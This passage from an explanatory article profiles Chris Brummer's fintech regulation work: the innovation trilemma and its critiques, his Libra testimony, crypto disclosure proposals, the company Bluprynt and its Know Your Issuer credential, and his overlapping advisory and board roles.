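Regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product on limited terms under a regulator's supervision, are the most ambitious of these tools. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority selects small groups of firms and can waive or modify rules for them. Australia's scheme let firms operate for twelve months without a licence if they had no more than 200 retail clients and limited their customers' total exposure to A$5 million. Hong Kong admitted only banks and their partners, which made its sandbox less open to new firms but gave it more experienced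 participants.

These limits protect the public but make the tests less informative. As Brummer and Yadav point out, an automated adviser that serves 200 clients well may not suit a larger and more varied group. It may also send so many people into similar risky funds that it endangers the market. If the model keeps learning, the version that the public eventually uses will also differ from the one that the regulator tested.

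### Cooperation at home and abroad

Brummer and Yadav do not claim that any of this removes the trilemma. They mainly recommend that regulators share what they know. In the United States, a fintech firm could apply to several agencies at once and receive one joint decision. The savings might let the agencies set stricter conditions without driving small firms away. Brummer and Yadav also want industry bodies to set standards and discipline their members, but only in support of public regulators, because self-regulation of swaps failed badly before 2008.

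They fear that countries will compete for fintech business by approving products too readily. They propose that existing bodies that work through soft law, such as the Financial Stability Board, agree on how to assess new technology. Similar coordination was missing after 2008, when the United States and the EU both made firms report their swap trades but chose different data fields, so supervisors could not easily add up the risks.

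Yadav was more guarded two years later. In *Fintech and International Financial Regulation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she gives several reasons common standards for fintech are harder to reach than the trilemma alone would suggest. The standards have to fit many legal systems and cover subjects as complicated as AI, so they are hard to word clearly. Firms outside traditional banking often have little experience of compliance, so strict standards cost more to enforce where such firms dominate. The countries that rely most on fintech may also be the least willing to burden it. In China, for example, the payments app Alipay had almost a billion users and handled about $16 trillion in 2019.

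Her last reason is a serious problem for the 2018 proposal. Brummer's theory of soft law relies on reputation and market pressure to overcome a country's reluctance, but the delays to Basel III show how weak these can be even among countries that helped write the standard.

### Is it really a trilemma?

Economists have an older trilemma, in which a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rates. If it cuts rates below those abroad, investors move money out until the country gives up either the fixed exchange rate or the lower interest rates. Brummer and Yadav offer no comparable mechanism to explain why their three goals would conflict, and each goal is a matter of degree.

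They also shift between claiming that regulators can achieve at most two of the goals and claiming that regulators can "fully achieve" at most two. The second version is easier to defend but less informative, since no regulator fully achieves any of them.

Some reforms would advance all three goals. If American and European regulators agreed on the same data fields for swaps, the rules would be simpler, supervisors would see more of the market and firms could build one reporting system instead of two. The authors themselves note that simple rules help new firms to enter a market and that new technology can help regulators to detect fraud. The trade-off seems to apply only after regulators have made such improvements. The trilemma is therefore a useful warning that a policy may set back one goal while advancing another, but it does not hold for every policy.

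Another objection is that the theory gives innovation too much weight by setting it beside market integrity. The SEC's stated mission covers investor protection, fair and efficient markets and capital formation, and Brummer and Yadav infer an interest in innovation from aims such as these. Saule Omarova, a law professor whom they cite, argues that fintech is changing the balance of power between public regulators and private financial firms. Hilary Allen, another law professor, thinks much of fintech profits from gaps in the law rather than from better technology. Both criticise fintech and fintech policy in general rather than the trilemma itself, but if they are right, society may lose little or nothing when a ban stops a new product.

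"Fintech and the Innovation Trilemma" doesn't separate worthwhile innovation from worthless innovation, so a regulator who uses the trilemma needs some other way to judge whether a product is worth having. The paper partly addresses this problem. It calls the results of deregulating swaps disastrous, says sandboxes should keep bad products out, and leaves regulators free to choose innovation as the goal to give up.

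### Brummer on AI and compliance in 2025

Brummer returned to these questions in The Architects' *Smart Compliance*, a podcast episode about generative AI. It probably dates from the second half of 2025, because he describes the federal law on stablecoins, which Congress passed that July, as new and about to take effect through agency rules. (Stablecoins are cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar.)

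Brummer said little about generative AI. Snigda Kumar, whose company Brico helps fintech firms obtain state licences, explained that compliance software using it can read the rules of fifty states, detect changes and match them to a company's data. This work once took teams of people months. She thought generative AI was still not good enough at carrying out tasks for people.

Brummer spoke mainly about how regulators should treat technology they do not yet understand. One of the hosts asked whether regulators could write rules for AI and stablecoins without waiting for a disaster. Brummer answered that it might take twenty years to learn whether a technology is any good, and that some risks would always be unknown. He therefore wanted regulators to let companies experiment with how they comply. If a company made an honest attempt to meet an unclear requirement and its tool fell short, he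 thought the regulator should take the attempt into account.

This idea extends the case for sandboxes from financial products to compliance tools. It also suits Brummer's business, since he founded Bluprynt, which sells compliance software. The idea is sensible when a tool's failure results in a late report, but harder to defend when the tool was supposed to protect customers, who would bear the loss even if the attempt was honest.

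Brummer's complaint about sandboxes had changed too. In 2018 he and Yadav worried that regulators might let weak products out too easily. On The Architects, he said that the requirements can be too high and that companies sometimes find it almost impossible to "graduate." He attributed some of regulators' caution to incentives, saying they get all the blame when things go badly and no credit when they go well. He thought more experiments would give them the evidence to act with less fear.

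He also described a "conveyor belt of policy", in which states try different approaches and the federal government adopts a single rule once they begin to agree. He said he could not work out when that moment comes.

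## Advisory posts, the Fintech Beat podcast and the company Bluprynt

After President Trump withdrew Brummer's nomination to the CFTC in 2017, Brummer kept working with financial regulators as an outside adviser. He also started a conference, a podcast and eventually a company. Much of this work dealt with what people should know before they buy a cryptoasset, and who should tell them.

### Advisory posts

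Most of the dates below come from the CV that Brummer (2025) gave the House Agriculture Committee. (It also gives the field of his doctorate, Germanic studies.)

| Post | Dates | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| Member, Subcommittee on Virtual Currencies, CFTC Technical Advisory Committee | 2018–2020 | Advises the CFTC on cryptoassets |
| Member, consultative working group on financial innovation, European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | 2018–2020 | Gives outside advice to the EU's securities regulator on new financial products |
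| Member, Treasury team, Biden-Harris transition | 2020–2021 | Prepared the new administration to take over the Treasury |
| Co-chair, Task Force on FinTech, Crypto, and National Security, Center for a New American Security | About 2022–2023 | Studied how new financial technology affects national security, for a Washington think tank |
| Member, Virtual Currency Advisory Board, New York Department of Financial Services | Undated | Advises the state agency that licenses crypto companies |
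| Nonresident senior fellow, Brookings Institution | Undated; not on the April 2025 CV | Does research on public policy |

The New York board advises a state regulator that is unusually powerful because crypto companies have needed its licence to serve New Yorkers since 2015. On the transition team, Brummer worked on fintech, financial inclusion, China's monetary system and systemic risk, which is the danger that one firm's failure brings down others. ECGI also lists racial equity among his topics there. From 2010 to 2017 he also sat on a Nasdaq panel on delisting, or removing companies from the exchange.

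### Testimony on Facebook's Libra

In March 2018 Brummer told the House Financial Services Committee that regulation of tokens should start from what everyday buyers need to know. He testified before the committee again on 17 July 2019, a month after Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency it hoped billions of people would use. Brummer (2019), in *99 Problems*, written testimony named after a Jay-Z song, complained that Facebook's white paper made big promises and gave few details. (A white paper is the document in which a token's sponsors describe it to potential buyers.)

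People would buy Libra with ordinary money, which would go into a reserve of bank deposits and government debt in several currencies. Facebook compared the coin to the euro, which buys about as much coffee tomorrow as it does today. Brummer objected that the reserve could keep Libra steady only against that mix of currencies. Suppose the reserve is half in dollars and half in euros, and an American buys $100 of Libra. If the euro then falls 10% against the dollar, the coins are worth $95, though coffee in America costs the same. Facebook had not told buyers in plain English that they could lose money this way.

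Brummer also found a conflict of interest in how the reserve would work. The Libra Association, a group of companies that included Facebook, would control it. Interest on the reserve would cover costs and development, and members, who had each paid at least $10 million to join, would receive the rest as dividends. On a $10 billion reserve, switching from assets that pay 1% to ones that pay 3% would bring in another $200 million a year. Members would gain from this, but coin holders would bear the losses if the riskier assets failed.

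He warned that holders might rush to cash in Libra even if nothing was wrong with the currencies in the reserve, for example after a hack or trouble at one of the companies. In March 2023, holders of USDC, a stablecoin backed by dollar assets, rushed to sell when Silicon Valley Bank failed, because USDC's issuer, Circle, had $3.3 billion of the reserve there. USDC fell below 90 cents before the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

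Libra also raised concerns about money laundering, because people could hold it at addresses with no link to their real names and exchanges could set up in countries with weak checks. But US law would require Calibra, Facebook's wallet company, to pass on a sender's name and address with certain transfers.

The testimony is weaker on whether Libra was a security. Brummer thought the members' investment tokens almost certainly were, because they paid dividends. The coins were harder to classify, because the Supreme Court's 1946 test requires buyers to expect a profit and Libra buyers would not. He therefore also considered *Reves v. Ernst & Young*, a 1990 case in which the Court held that a farm cooperative's notes were securities after weighing factors such as the parties' motives and how widely the cooperative had offered the notes. Brummer suggested that Libra buyers might similarly be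 lending the reserve money that authorised resellers would have to repay on demand. But earlier in the testimony he had complained that Facebook did not disclose whether resellers owed coin holders any such duty.

His comparison with exchange-traded funds is better. Large intermediaries trade directly with these funds, and the public buys and sells the shares on an exchange. Libra would have worked in much the same way, so its reserve might have had to register as an investment company, depending on how much of it was in securities. Facebook had not disclosed that.

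Brummer thought a company with Facebook's resources should disclose more even if its coin turned out not to be a security. When Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, asked about private companies issuing currency, he replied that anyone using other people's money should expect the government to want to know what they are doing with it.

Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, complained that politicians want to kill innovation they don't understand, according to Georgetown Law's *On the Hill* (2019). The complaint hardly applies to Brummer, who praised Libra's aims and asked for better disclosure. Libra's backers renamed it Diem and sold its technology in January 2022 without having launched a coin.

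### Fintech Beat and DC Fintech Week

Brummer co-founded the podcast Fintech Beat in 2019 and presented it with CQ Roll Call, a news organisation that covers Congress. He recorded it at their Washington studio, and at one stage new episodes came out every Tuesday. A typical episode lasted about half an hour, with Brummer discussing one subject with a regulator, lawyer, academic or company founder. One guest, Mark Branson, then Switzerland's top financial regulator, explained how Libra came to be based there and how he meant to regulate it. Another, the Circle executive Dante Disparte, appeared in March 2023, within days of the run on USDC.

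Several episodes of Georgetown Law's *Fintech Beat Podcast* were about AI. In "The ethical algorithm", Brummer asked the computer scientist Michael Kearns how to make financial algorithms respect fairness and privacy. Kearns and Aaron Roth argue in a book of the same name that designers can build such values into an algorithm as mathematical constraints, though this usually makes it less accurate. For example, a lender could require its model to reject creditworthy applicants at similar rates in two groups, even if the model then made slightly more mistakes overall.

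Brummer also discussed AI in capital markets with Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Roll Call's *Fintech Beat* carried an episode on the chatbot's intellectual property problems. In January 2025 the crypto lawyer Lewis Cohen joined Brummer for "AI Agents, Crypto and the Law", according to Play Podcasts. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people. An agent that controls a crypto wallet can spend money without a person approving each payment, but nobody can sue the agent if it spends the money badly.

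The podcast appears to have stopped. Podstatus' *Fintech Beat* (2025) dates the latest episode, about blockchain banking in Ukraine, to 24 February 2025. The podcast had reached episode 157 by April 2023 and has 189 in all, so Brummer made only about thirty more in nearly two years, compared with 49 in 2021.

DC Fintech Week is Brummer's annual conference. His CV dates it from 2016, but the first event was in 2017. According to Georgetown Law's *DC Fintech Week*, that event came several months after the launch of the national fintech charter. The conference is free to attend, and its speakers include regulators, founders, investors and academics.

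The conference is changing its name. According to a biography of Brummer on the crypto news site CoinDesk, it is now called Finchella. But the University of Maryland's *DC Fintech Week* (2026) still used the old name for the main day, 15 October 2026, at Amazon's second headquarters near Washington, and described Finchella as an expanded version with events throughout the year, under an organisation called The Fintech Foundation.

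### Disclosure for software without a company

Brummer set out a new approach to disclosure in "Disclosure, Dapps and DeFi", a 2022 article in the *Stanford Journal of Blockchain Law and Policy*. A dapp, or decentralised application, is a program that runs on a blockchain. In decentralised finance (DeFi), dapps provide services such as lending without a bank. A dapp's users may govern it through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose token holders vote on decisions.

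US securities law dates largely from the 1930s and assumes that a company is raising the money. The company's managers know things that investors cannot find out for themselves, so the law makes the managers publish accounts, risks and conflicts of interest. On the OWL Explains podcast episode *Disclosure Guidelines for Tokens*, Brummer said that buyers of a blockchain token need to ask different questions than they would if Ford were going public. A decentralized application (dapp) may have no chief executive, and on a public blockchain anyone can inspect its code and transactions. According to the episode summary for *DeFi and Disclosure* (2022), from the Institute of International Finance, a trade association for financial firms, much of the important information is therefore already available, but only to people with the technical skill to find it.

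A lending dapp's code might let three developers replace the program at any time and take depositors' money. Most depositors, unlike a programmer, could not discover this themselves. A company-style report might cover executive pay and office leases without mentioning the developers' power. Brummer proposed shorter, clearer disclosures of the kind common in consumer protection law, in a framework that could also be used in securities law. In this example, a plain sentence about the developers' power would help depositors more than lengthy accounts.

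In *A Crypto-native Disclosure Framework*, Wu drafted a sample form inspired by the article. It starts with a plain description of the product and its risks, followed by how many tokens exist, when insiders may sell and who can shut the program down. The form also covers facts that may not be visible on a blockchain, such as the terms that early investors negotiated privately.

Even a short disclosure form can be inaccurate. In a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Crypto Markets' Lack of Transparency Hurts Americans*, Senator Sherrod Brown cited Brummer's article for the point that crypto disclosures often contain errors or do not match a token's code. Investors can hold a company and its managers responsible for false statements, but when thousands of anonymous token holders run a dapp, it is unclear who should sign the form or be liable for its errors.

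Brummer later joined a working group that drafted voluntary US guidelines for one category of token. Sidley Austin's *Proposed U.S. Disclosure Guidelines for a Particular Category of Tokens* makes no recommendation about who should provide the information or when. The group could therefore agree on useful questions without first settling which laws apply, but it left open who should disclose, the problem that decentralisation makes hardest. A 2022 working paper by Brummer and Rodrigo Seira on "legal wrappers" offers a partial answer. A wrapper is a legal entity, such as a company or foundation, that can sign contracts for a DAO and could presumably sign a disclosure too.

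In a 2025 working paper, "A Developer Theory of Disclosure", Brummer suggests that disclosure law should cover what a "reasonable developer" would want to know as well as what an investor would. A programmer choosing a blockchain to build on may need to know how often it fails or who can change its rules, even without buying any tokens.

### How Bluprynt makes a white paper

Brummer founded Bluprynt in late 2023 to sell software for this kind of disclosure. He told a House Agriculture subcommittee in April 2025 that he had often asked the SEC to modernise its rules, but its leaders had no interest. The CFTC lacked the power it needed over spot markets, where people trade cryptoassets themselves rather than derivatives. He had led an international survey with the financial technology company Broadridge on what investors want to know before holding a cryptoasset. He concluded from this and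 other research that companies were producing information "to be filed, but not read."

Bluprynt's first market was Europe. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which the European Parliament approved in 2023, requires many token issuers to publish a machine-readable white paper. MiCA distinguishes two kinds of stablecoin from other cryptoassets and requires information about the people, technology and risks behind each token. Brummer told the subcommittee that hiring lawyers to write a white paper could cost tens of thousands of euros and take weeks, partly because MiCA does not define basic terms such as "conflict of interest".

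Bluprynt's product works much like tax software, according to The Block's *Crypto disclosure firm Bluprynt releases standards to help token issuers comply* (2024). An issuer sends in its information, and the software organises it. The issuer and its lawyers then review the result, and the software generates the white paper.

The software makes the document machine-readable by using a taxonomy, a standard set of labels for the information. If every issuer uses the same label for a token's environmental impact, an investor's computer can compare the figures in hundreds of white papers. ESMA had published a draft taxonomy, but Brummer estimated it covered only about 15% of what was needed. Bluprynt wrote a fuller one and shared it with ESMA in October 2024.

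This product differs considerably from the 2022 article's proposal for short documents that ordinary people could understand. A MiCA white paper is a regulatory form with many required entries. Cheaper forms help issuers, but buyers benefit only if someone turns the labelled data into something they will read. Bluprynt has also worked with the blockchains Avalanche and Aptos to attach regulatory information to tokens themselves, which could make the information easier to find.

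### Know Your Issuer

In 2025 Bluprynt introduced Know Your Issuer, a digital credential meant to prove who issued a token. Someone who buys a token may not know who created it, and a fraudster can name a token "USDC" in the hope that people mistake it for Circle's.

The issuer first states who it is and who may create, or "mint", new tokens. The risk advisory company Kroll has agreed to help check these claims. Bluprynt then embeds the credential in the token, with the issuer's verified identity, its authority to mint, the rules for governing the token and any changes in its status. A wallet or exchange can read the credential before it lets customers trade the token. Flourish Ventures' *Why We Invested in Bluprynt* explains that the company prefers credentials to writing compliance rules into each token's smart contract, because a credential should be easier to update when the law changes.

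The credential could stop a simple kind of fraud, but it does not show that a token is safe. Genuine USDC fell below 90 cents in 2023. There may also be a conflict of interest if issuers pay for their own credentials, just as issuers of bad mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them highly before 2008. An outside check by Kroll reduces this risk, though less so if the issuer also pays for the check.

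Bluprynt piloted the product with Circle, which issues USDC, and Paxos, which issues PayPal's stablecoin, PYUSD. Bluprynt described USDC and PYUSD as the two largest dollar stablecoins, but Tether's USDT is larger than either.

### Funding

Hamilton reported in May 2024 that Bluprynt had raised $1.7 million (*Leading Crypto-Policy Academic in Washington to Open Disclosure Firm Bluprynt*). Its early backers included the trading app Robinhood, former PayPal chief executive Dan Schulman, investor Mark Cuban and former CFTC chairman Chris Giancarlo.

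In February 2026, Bluprynt announced a further $4.25 million in funding, led by Valor Capital Group. Robinhood invested again, and other investors included Coinbase Ventures, Cultivation Capital and Flourish. The company said it was also developing compliance tools with several partners at the Bermuda Monetary Authority and expected to be working with regulators around the world by the end of the year. Flourish wrote that Bluprynt was following nearly two dozen prospects and would now try to turn pilots into contracts.

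### Company boards and overlapping roles

In 2021 Brummer joined the boards of Public Holdings, K2 Integrity and Fannie Mae. Public Holdings runs the investing app Public.com, and K2 Integrity advises companies on risk and compliance. Fannie Mae, which has been under federal control since 2008, buys home loans from lenders so that they can lend again. In 2023 Brummer became a director of PayPal Digital, a PayPal subsidiary.

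In March 2025, Fannie Mae's regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, removed Brummer and seven other directors from the company's board, including the economist Simon Johnson. Bill Pulte, the agency's new director, made himself chairman and also removed six directors from Freddie Mac, which does similar work. National Mortgage News' *New FHFA chief revamps Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's boards* connects the changes to the Trump administration's effort to streamline the public sector and reports no complaint about Brummer personally.

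Brummer began working for crypto companies in 2021, when Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, made him its scholar in residence and a senior adviser. He held both positions until 2023 and published "Disclosure, Dapps and DeFi" while advising Paradigm, which invests in the kind of business the paper discusses. During the same period he co-chaired the national security task force and sat on Fannie Mae's board. In September 2023 DC Fintech Week (2023) announced that it would hold one day of that year's conference at Fannie Mae's offices.

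Bluprynt increased the overlap between Brummer's roles. He told CoinDesk in 2024 that he would remain a professor and keep organising the conference. By 2025 he was a director of PayPal Digital while his company was running a pilot on PayPal's stablecoin. Two of his backers, Jules and Jeremy Kroll, had founded K2 Integrity, where he was also a director. Giancarlo had chaired the CFTC when Brummer joined its virtual currency subcommittee. Brummer's work with ESMA was less closely connected to the company, since he left its working group four years before Bluprynt shared the taxonomy.

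The change is clearest in his testimony. In 2019 he told the House he was testifying "solely in my academic capacity". In 2025 he introduced himself as a professor and Bluprynt's chief executive, and devoted much of his statement to the company's products. He had called for better token disclosure since at least 2018, so that view did not originate with the business. But he now has a financial interest in how regulators act on disclosure, especially if they require machine-readable documents or credentials attached to tokens.
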